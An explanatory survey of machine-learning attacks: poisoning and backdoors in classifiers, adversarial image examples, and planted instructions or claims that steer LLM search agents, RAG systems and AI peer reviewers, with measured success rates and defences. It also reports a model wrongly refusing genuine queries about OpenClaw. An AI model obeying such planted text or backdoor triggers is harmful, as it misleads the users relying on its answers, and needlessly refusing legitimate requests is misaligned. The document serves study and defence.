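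Attacking a small group can still take many poisoned examples. The lender calculates a separate rate for each group, so changing group B's rate affects nobody else. But most models share parameters between groups, and an attacker who moves the decision boundary for one group may have to move it for its neighbours too. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) measured how much poison it took to make a linear classifier misclassify at least half of a group. In one artificial dataset where the classes overlapped, even the hardest group they show took poison equal to only 3.5% of the training set's size. In another where the classes were well separated, the amount ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%.

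The size of the group did not predict well how many altered examples an attack needed, either there or in US census data with thousands of demographic groups. A better predictor was how much worse the model would have to fit the clean data to get the group wrong. If some model can misclassify the group and still fit everything else, the attack needs few altered examples. A group should therefore count as "sparse" only if few other examples constrain the model's answers for it, which excludes a small group surrounded by many other examples.

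Average accuracy can also hide the damage. In this example it falls by only 0.8 points, which few operators would investigate. A lender that checked group B using the same records would find a repayment rate of 63.6%, which would appear to justify the refusals. To detect the manipulation, the lender would need records that the attacker could not have altered.

An attacker can sometimes avoid even the 0.8 points. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, studied an attacker who can rewrite a random share α of the records. They proved that, however much data is collected, every learning algorithm has some problem on which, at least half the time, it produces a classifier with the best possible accuracy but an unnecessary gap between the two groups' approval rates. The extra gap is at least α/(2*m*), where *m* is the smaller group's share of the population,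 and it can't exceed 100 points. For the lender, where α is 0.2% and *m* is 2%, that is at least 5 percentage points. An attacker who controls 4% of the data could force the full 100.

These are deliberately constructed worst cases. Konstantinov and Lampert also showed that, given enough data, algorithms that weigh fairness alongside accuracy can limit the damage to about this size. The invented lender does much worse because it has no such safeguard, and its fixed cut-off turns a small shift in one rate into a refusal for everyone. Later experiments on real datasets measure how large such disparities between groups become.

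### Why a backdoor leaves normal behaviour alone

A backdoor works through some part of the input that clean examples hardly use. Suppose every clean training picture has a black pixel, stored as 0, in one corner. A linear model multiplies that 0 by the pixel's weight, so the weight doesn't affect any clean picture's score. An attacker then adds a picture labelled "cat" that is black except for a bright pixel in that corner. To fit it, training gives the corner pixel a positive weight. A bright enough corner pixel will now make the model answer "cat", while clean pictures get the same scores as before.

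*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that the clean and poisoned linear models agree on all clean inputs in this situation. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) gives a more general condition. It defines a family of models' memorisation capacity as the number of extra, irrelevant sets of inputs it can memorise on top of the correct classifier. A backdoor attack can't succeed if that capacity is zero, and an attacker can plant *k* backdoors at once if it is at least *k*. Large neural networks can memorise even random labels, so their memorisation capacity is high.

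Most real triggers overlap a little with clean data. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed this case in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data form two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class, and the attacker shifts a fraction of one class by a trigger and relabels it. The poison makes the classifier slightly more accurate on one class and less accurate on the other, and to a first approximation these effects cancel. The remaining change in accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoned fraction, so when that fraction is small, the attack barely changes the result of the accuracy test that an operator would normally run.

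Seddik and Seddik also worked out how strong the trigger has to be. If the attacker uses a hundredth as much poison, the trigger must be ten times stronger for a model with fixed features, but only about three times stronger for a model that learns its own features, because that model develops a detector for the trigger. On data modelled on handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with a learned feature and 15% without one. The exact solution assumes that the learned feature lines up perfectly with the trigger. When the feature was found by training instead, it reached 60% to 95% of the maximum overlap.

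### A share of the data or a number of examples

In theory, an attack might need to poison either a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples, however large the training set grows. If it needs a fixed share, a training set ten times larger requires ten times as many poisoned examples.

The fixed-share view goes back to a result of Kearns and Li, which Konstantinov and Lampert extended. If an attacker controls a share α of the data, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate closer than roughly α to the best possible, even with unlimited data. The proof compares two cases that require different classifiers but differ only in some rare examples. The attacker edits those examples so that both cases produce identical training data, and no algorithm can distinguish them.

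The lower bound on excess error is higher if the attacker knows which test case to target. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that the excess error can then be of order √(*d*η), where η is the poisoned share of the training data and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. Because of the square root, cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth reduces this bound only to a tenth.

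The tolerable share of poisoned examples also depends on the task. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the best learner needs *n* clean examples to get a case right, no defence can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of size *N*. The intuition is that beyond this point, any *n* examples drawn from the data will probably include a poisoned one. They proved this for several simplified tasks, against an attacker who knows how the clean data are distributed and can both add and remove examples. For the lender, only one record in 50 concerns group B, so learning about group B takes about 50 times as many records as learning about borrowers in general, and the tolerable share of poison is about 50 times smaller.

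At the other extreme, Peinemann and colleagues proved that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor, even if the attacker hasn't seen the clean data. For a linear classifier, their proof requires the example to have a size *r* of more than

½(*n*τ*R* + √(*n*²τ²*R*² + 4/*C*)).

Here *n* is the number of clean examples, *R* is their maximum size, τ is an upper bound on how closely any clean example lines up with the poisoned one, and *C* is the weight that training gives to errors. Usually *r* has to grow with *n*, so a single poisoned example must be very large to outweigh a large dataset. An outlier filter might well catch such an example, but Peinemann and colleagues did not study detection. If the clean data have no component in the poisoned direction, τ is zero and the condition becomes *r* > 1/√*C*, which does not depend on the size of the dataset. For deep networks, the proof also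 requires that the layers be wide enough and that the attacker know more about the model. In tests on several standard datasets, examples far smaller than the formula requires were enough.

The lender example shows how both views can be right. Suppose the training data grow from 10,000 records to 1,000,000. If group B grows in proportion, to 20,000 records, the attacker needs 1,539 false defaults instead of 16. If all the new records come from other groups, 16 are still enough, though they make up only 0.0016% of the data. So clean data dilute an attack only if they bear on the behaviour it targets. A rare trigger phrase may appear nowhere in the clean text, in which case adding more clean text doesn't dilute the attack. This may be why *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found 250 documents sufficient for every size of language model tested.

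Seddik and Seddik offer their detector as a mechanism for that finding, but it explains only part of it. In their model, if the amount of clean data grows sixteenfold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the trigger must still be twice as strong. Feature learning weakens the dependence on the share of poisoned examples but doesn't remove it.

### What defences can guarantee

Robust statistics reduces the damage from bad data by limiting the influence of extreme values. One absurd entry can move an average as far as the attacker likes, but it can barely move a median. This would stop a poisoned example with enormous values, but it wouldn't help the lender, since a false default looks exactly like a real one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes the general point that defences against poisoning depend on assumptions about the structure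 of clean data. Jagielski and colleagues proved that models which decide locally, such as those that copy the label of the nearest training examples, are inherently open to subpopulation attacks, because whoever supplies most of the examples in a region determines the model's answer there.

Certified defences guarantee a limit on the effect of poisoned records without having to detect them. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Wang and colleagues analyse, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote. Adding or removing one record affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If 70 of 100 models vote to approve an applicant and 30 vote to refuse, each vote that switches to refusal narrows the lead by two, so adding or removing up to 19 records cannot overturn the result.

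But each model sees only a fraction of the data. If the lender splits its 10,000 records into 100 parts, each part has about two records from group B. A part with exactly two has a repayment rate above 65% only if both borrowers repaid, which happens about half the time. The vote on group B could then easily go either way, and the lender may refuse the group even without an attack. The certificate guarantees only that a limited number of altered records won't change the answer, and that answer may already be wrong.

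If the lethal dose conjecture holds, no defence can do much better than this kind of voting, provided the individual models need as few examples as possible to learn. Wang and colleagues therefore tried to make the individual models learn more from less data. By changing only how they varied the training pictures, they doubled the number of altered examples that the defence could certifiably withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a traffic-sign dataset, with no loss of accuracy.

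## Experiments on image classifiers: where the errors fall

Studies that record which wrong labels an attack produced usually publish a confusion matrix, a table of how often pictures of each class receive each label. In most of these tables, when an attack is computed separately for each picture, the model assigns a wrong label that had scored fairly high before the attack. The main exceptions are attacks that apply the same alteration to every picture, which can make the model assign the same few labels to very different pictures.

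### Runner-up labels on ImageNet

Ozbulak and colleagues found that when an adversarial example made for one network also fooled another, the second network's wrong label was among its top five predictions for the original photograph 71% of the time. They started with 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. Five of the networks were conventional designs and two were vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. The researchers altered each photograph to fool one network and then tested it on the others, which gave 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred. The correct label ranked first for each original photograph, so 71% of the wrong labels came from the next four classes, out of 999 possible wrong ones. About 60% came from the classes ranked second and third.

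The attacks steered each photograph toward a chosen label on the surrogate network, but targeted attacks rarely transfer on ImageNet. On a second network, they mostly just pushed the photograph away from the correct label, and that network then assigned it one of its own next most likely labels.

ImageNet's labels are arranged in a hierarchy, so we can also check whether the new label was related to the old one. The "by chance" column below shows what we would expect if the attack picked a wrong label at random.

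| Original picture shows | Labels in the group | New label in the same group | By chance | New label in the original top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog or other canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| A bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| A cat or other feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| A musical instrument | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% | 74.1% |
| An aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% | 62.2% |
| A mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

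For mechanisms, the category tree barely helps predict the new label, but the model's own ranking of labels predicts it nearly as well as it does for birds. This makes sense if mechanisms are grouped by dictionary definition and don't look alike.

The experiment has two limits. The researchers kept only photographs that every network got right, so there are no ordinary errors on them to compare with. They also allowed changes of up to 38/255 of the brightness range, almost five times the 8/255 common in other experiments, to collect many successful transfers.

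### Hard class pairs

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, which makes its confusion matrices easier to read. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* reports that an untargeted PGD attack made a normally trained network label almost half of the dog pictures "cat" and over 40% of the cat pictures "dog". If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each label would get at most about 11% of a class's pictures.

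Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, found similar pairs in 17 networks trained to resist attack. Averaged over the networks, most errors were confusions between a few pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks, and the networks mistook each class in a pair for the other about equally often. They also mistook planes for ships, and deer for birds or frogs, probably because the photographs share similar backgrounds.

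Part of this concentration comes from the attack. The usual untargeted attack keeps pushing toward the same nearby labels, even when a different label would be easier to reach. Schwinn and colleagues added random noise to the network's output scores during the attack, which made the attack explore more directions. On one network, this cut accuracy under attack from 18% to 8%, so some pictures that had resisted the usual attack could still be misclassified.

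Researchers can also aim an attack at each wrong label in turn and record which ones it can reach. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) did this on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. On an adversarially trained network, attacks from one animal to another succeeded much more often than attacks from an animal to a vehicle. The pattern was weaker on a normally trained network, perhaps because the attack could reach almost any label. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same division in other datasets, including the ten-class STL-10, where attacked images of dogs were almost never classified as trucks.

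### Changing a single pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, let the attacker change only one pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture, to any colour. Their method needs only the network's output scores. It tries 400 candidate changes, combines them to make new ones, keeps whichever score better and repeats. They attacked three networks, running the method nine times on each of 500 pictures, once for each wrong label.

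Attacks could make the networks mislabel 64% to 73% of the pictures, depending on the network. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded only 17% to 23% of the time, so the average picture could be given about two of the nine wrong labels. Cats were often mislabeled as dogs but hardly ever as automobiles. Most pairs of classes could be confused about equally easily in both directions, but ships were often mislabeled as airplanes and the reverse was rare. Such exceptions differed between networks, which would make them hard for an attacker to exploit without testing the target first.

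Random search achieved much of the same success, especially on the first network. Trying random pixels and colours changed the label on 50%, 42% and 16% of pictures for the three networks, compared with 69%, 73% and 64% for the guided search. These pictures came from a version of CIFAR-10 that includes blurred, rotated and noisy copies. On the standard test pictures, the guided attack succeeded only 23% to 35% of the time. Su and colleagues compared the success rates of the two searches but not the labels they produced, so we can't tell whether random pixels also turned cats into dogs.

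Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, varying where the pixel could go. On a VGG-16 network, the attack succeeded on 43% of pictures when it could use any pixel, 42% when limited to the object and 18% when limited to the background. The attack easily made the network label dogs as cats but almost never as ships, and this pattern largely disappeared when the pixel had to lie in the background. That suggests the confusion between particular pairs comes more from features of the animals than from their surroundings, at least for this attack.

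The experiment also shows that an attacker who can change a few more pixels is much less limited to the nearest label. The attack on VGG-16 produced a specified label 23% of the time with one pixel and 68% of the time with three.

### When the label jumps somewhere unrelated

*Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) compared seven attacks on four ImageNet networks, using 10,000 photographs that the networks had classified correctly. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, swapped the first and second labels in almost every case, and the original label never fell below third place. PGD pushed the original label much further down. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rises as the original label drops in the ranking, PGD scored between 0.68 and 0.83, compared with 0.02 for DeepFool.

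ImageNet has over 100 dog breeds, and PGD and the other attacks computed for individual pictures mostly changed the label from one breed to another. The new label can therefore be similar to the correct one even when the drop for the correct label is large.

A universal pattern, by contrast, can concentrate a classifier's predictions on a small share of the labels. After Mopuri and colleagues added one such pattern to all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation photographs, GoogLeNet used only 17% of the 1,000 labels. The collection contains 50 photographs of each class, so a reasonably accurate network would use nearly all the labels on the unaltered photographs.

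Other alterations can have a similar effect when the same kind is applied to every picture. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) compared a ResNet-50's confusion matrices for clean pictures with those for pictures under various disguises. Some disguises only amplified confusions the network already had, such as dog with bear or car with van. But changing the perspective led the network to label many pictures "clock", and adding texture led it to label many "elephant". Warnecke and Rieck's "window screen" result fits the same pattern. An alteration that itself looks like something, such as mesh or rough skin, can lead a classifier to give many unrelated pictures that thing's label.

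Texture also helps to explain some errors on unaltered photographs. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) examined such photographs that networks misclassify with high confidence, and found that they typically contained a texture unlike the usual texture of their true class. A surprising label is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tampered with a picture.

People may also see no relation between the correct label and the wrong one even though the two are related for the network. Mopuri and colleagues found that a DeepFool attack made a network mislabel brain coral as jackfruit. The two are far apart in meaning, but both have a bumpy surface, and jackfruit was already the network's second-ranked label before the attack.

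In other cases the attacker picks the strange label. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* describes a patch covering 2% of a picture that made a network classify a daisy as a jaguar, and another that made it classify a subway train as a milk can. These targeted errors show that attacks can reach distant labels, but they aren't evidence of which labels an untargeted attack would produce.

Errors commonly concentrate in particular classes, but how strongly and in which classes depends on the network as well as the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) reports that one conventional network's errors under attack spread across the other CIFAR-10 classes, while most errors of several networks designed by automated search fell on "cat".

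### More of the same errors, or new ones?

Telling whether an attack creates a bias or amplifies an existing confusion requires a baseline of errors on unmanipulated images. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) provide one for broad groups of classes. They counted how many of a network's wrong labels still belonged to the right group, such as a ship labelled "airplane" (both are vehicles). CIFAR-10 has two such groups, and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, has 20. Random labels would stay in the right group about 50% of the time for CIFAR-10 and 5% for CIFAR-100.

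| Training method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 80.0% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 75.6% | 35.6% | 39.1% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 77.4% | 77.1% | 34.8% | 38.2% |

The attack made errors far more frequent but barely changed how they divided between groups. Wrong labels became slightly less likely to fall in the right group on CIFAR-10 and slightly more likely to on CIFAR-100. These small shifts may be real. If the standard CIFAR-10 network was right on 95% of the 10,000 test pictures before the attack, it made 500 errors. The share of those errors in the right group then has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a drop of 4.5 points is probably not noise. The drop is still small compared with the gap between chance and the share either before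 or after the attack.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that untargeted PGD mostly amplifies confusions the model already has, because the groups are broad. If an attack turned all of a network's dog-to-cat errors into dog-to-frog errors, the CIFAR-10 figures would stay the same, since all three are animals. Full confusion matrices, including one for random noise, are needed to settle the question.

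Amplification of existing biases doesn't fully explain the errors that universal patterns cause. These patterns also change the distribution of answers, as shown by the clocks and elephants and by the drop from nearly all of ImageNet's labels to 17% of them. So whether an attack creates a bias or amplifies one depends largely on whether the attacker tailors the change to each picture.

Untargeted tests also understate what an attacker can do when they care which wrong label the network gives. Ma and colleagues designed an attack that tries every label outside the correct group until one works, because confusing a pedestrian with a car is far more dangerous than confusing a car with a bus. A network could do well on the usual benchmark, where most errors stay within a group, and still be vulnerable to this attack.

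These results come from classifiers, most built between 2012 and 2021, that choose one label from a fixed list. A current model that answers questions about pictures in free text has no such list, and its most likely wrong answer depends on the question as well as the picture. Its errors might follow the same pattern, but we can't estimate how strongly from these percentages.

### Classes that are easier to attack

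Networks under attack also misclassify some classes much more often than others. Schwinn and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures on each of their 17 networks. All 17 classified the same 3,319 pictures correctly despite the attack, and all 17 misclassified another 2,471. Planes, cars, horses, ships and trucks were more common in the first group, and birds, cats, deer and dogs in the second. The networks would presumably have misclassified some of the second group without the attack, so the attack is not responsible for the whole gap.

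All 17 networks had defences, and adversarial training can widen the gaps in accuracy between classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* summarises earlier work which found that adversarially trained models can lose much more accuracy on classes with few training pictures. Xu and colleagues (2021) found large gaps even when every class had the same number of pictures. One plausible reason is that adversarial training requires the network to give the right label to everything within a certain distance of each training picture. This is harder for cats and dogs than for cats and trucks, because pictures of cats and dogs lie closer to the boundary between the two classes.

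One proposed remedy, from Xu and colleagues, gives weaker classes more weight in training and requires a wider safety margin for them. Another, the self-paced method, gives more weight to pairs of classes that the network represents similarly. For each picture, it measures how closely the network's internal representation aligns with each wrong class and increases the loss weight of the closer ones. Separating cats from dogs therefore counts more in training than separating cats from trucks.

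With this method, the share of attacked dog pictures misclassified as cats fell from almost half to 30.6%. Because that share is calculated over all attacked dog pictures, a defence that reduced every kind of error equally would also lower it. To show that the method made the remaining errors less concentrated, one would have to compare the share of misclassified dog pictures that were labelled "cat" before and after.

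Ma and colleagues took another route and split the task between several networks. One network first estimates the broad group, and a specialist for each group then chooses among its members. The probability of a label is

*P*(label) = *P*(group) × *P*(label, given the group),

and each network gets its own adversarial training. They report that this makes errors across groups much harder to cause. It does so by protecting the distinction between groups, so it makes sense only if someone has decided in advance which mistakes would be the worst.

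These experiments measured gaps in error rates between kinds of animals and vehicles, so we can't infer from them how large the gaps would be between groups of people.

### Testing the same changes on people

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) tested whether the faint noise in an adversarial example influences people who see the picture very briefly. Noise that means nothing to people should make their mistakes more frequent without pulling them toward the label the attacker chose. As a control, the researchers added the attack pattern upside down, which keeps the amount of noise the same but breaks its alignment with the picture. People made more mistakes with the aligned pattern, and when the true class was not among the permitted answers, their choices leaned toward the attacker's class.

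*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) began with a similar test on 38 people. The attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) over the upside-down control. But the changes were large, at up to 32 of 256 brightness levels, and might have caused errors just by hiding important parts of the picture.

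The researchers therefore ran further experiments with fainter changes and no time limit. In the one that best isolates the direction of the effect, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette. An attack had pushed one version toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". People were asked to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks and the more truck-like version in others. Someone who simply preferred the sharper or less noisy picture would choose the same one both times, and the two answers would cancel out.

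People picked the version that matched the attack more often than chance, by 5 to 7 percentage points on average across the different strengths. At the faintest strength, two brightness levels, they did so on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that the researchers had not used to prepare the attack. The human effect was statistically reliable but small. Cohen's *d* was 0.18, so people's average preference for the matching version was about a fifth of the spread between people. Veerabadran and colleagues consider inattention a minor factor in the gap between people and the network.

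Participants made few errors when classifying a single picture, even with changes of 16 brightness levels. The bias appeared when neither answer was correct and a faint cue could tip the choice. A picture's influence on people correlated only weakly with its influence on a separate network (0.13 to 0.29 in the three main experiments).

Earlier work claimed greater agreement between people and machines. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 87% of participants did better than chance at guessing the machine's labels for pictures with small patches. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images was weak and varied greatly from picture to picture. Much of the remaining agreement appeared to come from educated guessing, in which people matched a superficial feature such as colour to one of the few answers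 on offer. When the researchers controlled for this, agreement fell to nearly chance.

Veerabadran and colleagues used much fainter changes, which give people less to guess from, and still found an effect. They suggest that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistics of natural pictures. Attacks prepared on two different network designs both moved people's choices in the intended direction, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on one design. In a direct comparison, people found the changes from a self-attention network more convincing than those from a convolutional one. Self-attention is the design behind vision transformers, while a convolutional network builds its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The self-attention network's changes followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to prefer the picture with the stronger edges.

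## Experiments on language models: text planted in what they read

Attackers can change a language model's answer with ordinary sentences, because strangers write much of what the model reads. A chatbot that consults a web page receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the page as a single sequence of text, and all of it affects the model's scores for the next fragment. The software can mark where the page begins and ends, but the markers are also text in that sequence. Training can make a model less likely to obey commands between the markers, but it doesn't stop those commands from affecting the scores.

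A planted instruction, such as an order to rank a certain hotel first, is easier to defend against than a planted claim, such as that the hotel has the best reviews in the city. Developers can train a model to ignore every instruction on a web page, because it can do its job without following them, but the model can't ignore every claim when the user wants an answer based on the page's contents.

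### Planted instructions and planted claims compared

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared the two on 13 models from late 2025 and 2026. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and for each picked a product or service an attacker might want to promote. They then replaced the top one or three of ten real search results with fabricated ones. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the attacker's product.

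| What the attacker planted | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction on one page | 0.3% |
| A hidden claim in the same place | 2.4% |
| A claim in the search summary but not on the page | 1.2% |
| One page from a fake authority | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A fake authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in wording. On Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model overall, hidden instructions succeeded 2.3% of the time and hidden claims 18.2%. The last two rows also differ from the others in the number of pages. When Chen and colleagues varied that number on Gemini 3 Flash, attacks succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two seemingly independent sources and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made almost no difference.

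The researchers also ran every question on the unaltered search results, and scored how close each answer came to the attacker's goal on a scale from 0 to 1. Successful attacks raised that score by 0.69 on average. Failed attacks hardly changed it on average, but 15% of those that used a fake authority and two pages citing it moved the answer at least 0.3 towards the attacker's goal, a bias that the success rate doesn't count.

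### Ranking and recommending products

By 2024, several teams had shown that text added to a product's description could move it up a language model's ranking. Each team used its own products, prompts and scoring, so nobody could compare the results. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, tested 15 such methods on the same 729 items, mostly consumer products. They measured the gain as

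(rank before − rank after) / (*L* − 1),

where *L* is the length of the list, so that a move from last place to first scores 1. They shuffled the list into ten different orders and used the median rank, because language models favour certain positions.

The best method, which repeatedly queries the ranking model and keeps what works, gained 0.18, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten. It moved 24% of items into first place from lower down. The six strongest styles of ordinary rewriting, done without access to the ranking model, gained 0.08 to 0.13. Text computed from the ranking model's gradients, which requires white-box access, gained at most 0.03. It gained so little because the attackers didn't know the exact prompt the ranking system would use and had tuned their text to a different one.

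Nimase and colleagues also scored one gradient attack's texts with two test scripts. The average gain was 0.25 under the attack's original script and 0.05 under the shared one. Early success rates in this field may therefore reflect the test as much as the attack. The benchmark's four language models are older and mostly small, so its results are better evidence about how the methods compare than about current products.

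Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested two newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked for the best restaurants, hotels or wildlife tours in a named city and saved the pages that the models' search tool found. They then edited one saved page to promote a real business and gave the model the full set again, in the same order. Before the edit, the business was missing from the model's list in seven of the eight combinations of question and model, and was third in the other.

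The promoted business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, with up to 20 attempts per trial. It never ranked first in 160 runs with unaltered pages, so chance variation can't explain the result. When the researchers reran each of the 62 successful edits ten times, the business came first in 94% of runs on Haiku and 58% on Sonnet. But only 12 trials succeeded on the first attempt, so an attacker who couldn't observe the model's answers would do much worse. The 124 trials used only eight set-ups, with success rates from 26% to 100%.

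Claims again worked better than instructions. In a page's visible text, claims achieved an average gain of 0.96 and instructions 0.21, on nearly the same measure as *GEO-Bench*. Caville and colleagues report that Sonnet's output sometimes identified a planted instruction and the page it came from, but did not consistently flag planted claims. On the one question where they could test transfer in both directions, edits developed on Sonnet always worked on Haiku, while edits developed on Haiku worked on Sonnet only 17.5% of the time.

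A planted claim can promote a brand that doesn't exist. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) took real search results for 225 products and replaced the main brand name on the top three pages with an invented one. Twelve models then recommended the invented brand 13% to 74% of the time, averaging 43%. No model recommended it in 275 control runs on the original pages. When a model recommended the invented brand, it put that brand first 57% of the time.

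Errors were most common in categories where the models had the least prior knowledge. The invented brand appeared in 82% of answers about restaurants but only 23% of those about phones and computers. To measure prior knowledge, Luo and Chen asked six of the models for recommendations without search results. The more these recommendations agreed on real brands in a category, the less often the invented brand appeared (*r* = −0.65 across 15 categories). The same weakness makes data voids attractive to attackers, except that here the void is in the model's own knowledge.

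Longer reasoning didn't protect the models in general. Two models recommended the invented brand more often with reasoning switched on, by 18 and 9 percentage points. But answers in which a model considered the invented brand and rejected it involved about six times as much reasoning as the others, so sustained scrutiny may help even if moderate scrutiny doesn't.

#### Two tests that disagree about the same models

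Both of the larger experiments replaced the top three of ten search results, but the four models tested in both ranked in nearly opposite orders.

| Model | Three fabricated pages that agree (Chen and colleagues) | Brand name swapped on three real pages (Luo and Chen) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.3% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.7% | 13.3% |

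Chen and colleagues fabricated whole pages, mostly on high-stakes topics, and let the model search again. Luo and Chen changed only a name on otherwise genuine pages, asked mainly about consumer goods in Chinese, and gave the model a fixed set of results. They also counted any appearance of the brand in the answer.

The kind of page probably explains part of the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first experiment, the model often flagged the fabricated pages as possibly coordinated and based its answer on the other pages. In the second, it was the only one of twelve models to recommend the invented brand less often when the whole page was fabricated than when only the name had been changed. It may be good at spotting pages that look like promotion, which wouldn't help against a genuine review with one word replaced. Neither experiment isolates the cause, though, and a single success rate clearly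 isn't enough to judge how safe a model is.

A model that resists planted text can also wrongly reject genuine information. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant, using unaltered search results. In eight of ten cases, it denied that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on route was legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini gave useful answers in all ten. But when the results contained three fabricated pages, GPT-5.4-mini recommended a made-up add-on every time and gave the command to install it, while Claude refused every time.

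### Answering from a seeded document collection

Many organisations connect a language model to a private collection of documents, such as manuals or company records. Bias is easier to measure in answers to factual questions than in recommendations, because a factual question has a correct answer and the attacker picks a specific wrong one. An attack succeeds when the model gives that wrong answer, so the error is always in the direction the attacker chose.

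PoisonedRAG is the standard early experiment. Its attackers added five false passages per question to large public collections. According to *Architecture Matters* (2026), several models then gave the attackers' answer over 90% of the time. The system retrieved five passages for each question, so the false ones could fill every slot, leaving the model with no passage that contradicted them. Even millions of legitimate documents therefore offer little protection if only five passages reach the model and the attacker's passages closely match the question.

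A later attack, CorruptRAG, needed only one false passage per question and succeeded 95% to 97% of the time on a standard set of questions. The model could have seen honest passages beside the false one. *Architecture Matters* also notes that false passages still worked in more advanced retrieval systems, although systems built on Claude resisted them much better than others did.

Recent experiments confirm that an attack's success depends on the model. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, planted a single document that names the correct answer and disputes it. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, this was the most successful of the attacks they compared for all three collections of questions. Other attacks did better on some other models. A system that resists one kind of false document may therefore accept another.

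Checking each document separately isn't enough either. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and Chen (2026) spread a false claim over several passages that each looked harmless, and the model reached the false conclusion by combining them. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on three models. They propose keeping the passages apart while the model processes them, and report that this largely stops the attack. This defence might also make ordinary questions harder to answer when the evidence is spread over several documents.

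### Scoring papers in AI peer review

Academic peer review suits experiments on biased scores because papers already have scores from human reviewers, and researchers can give an AI reviewer the same paper with and without a change. These experiments also have practical relevance, since some conferences have begun to use AI reviews and some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in real papers.

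The first experiments with hidden instructions gave mixed results, largely because the models rated papers highly even without them. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) reached acceptance rates of up to 100%, but many of the models accepted over 95% of papers without any instruction. *Publish to Perish* (2025) found that GPT-4o rated papers highly with or without the instruction, which therefore had no clear effect. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), an instruction hidden in 1,441 papers raised the average rating by about 0.35 points, to 7.21. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

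Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, avoided this ceiling by looking at papers that each AI reviewer had first scored below 8 out of 10. They hid one instruction in each of 898 machine-learning papers from three conferences and tested 12 models. Gemini 3 Flash raised its score for 73% to 74% of the papers it had first scored below 8, depending on the conference, and 63% to 69% reached at least 8. GPT-5.4 raised its score for 7% to 13%, and fewer than 5% reached 8.

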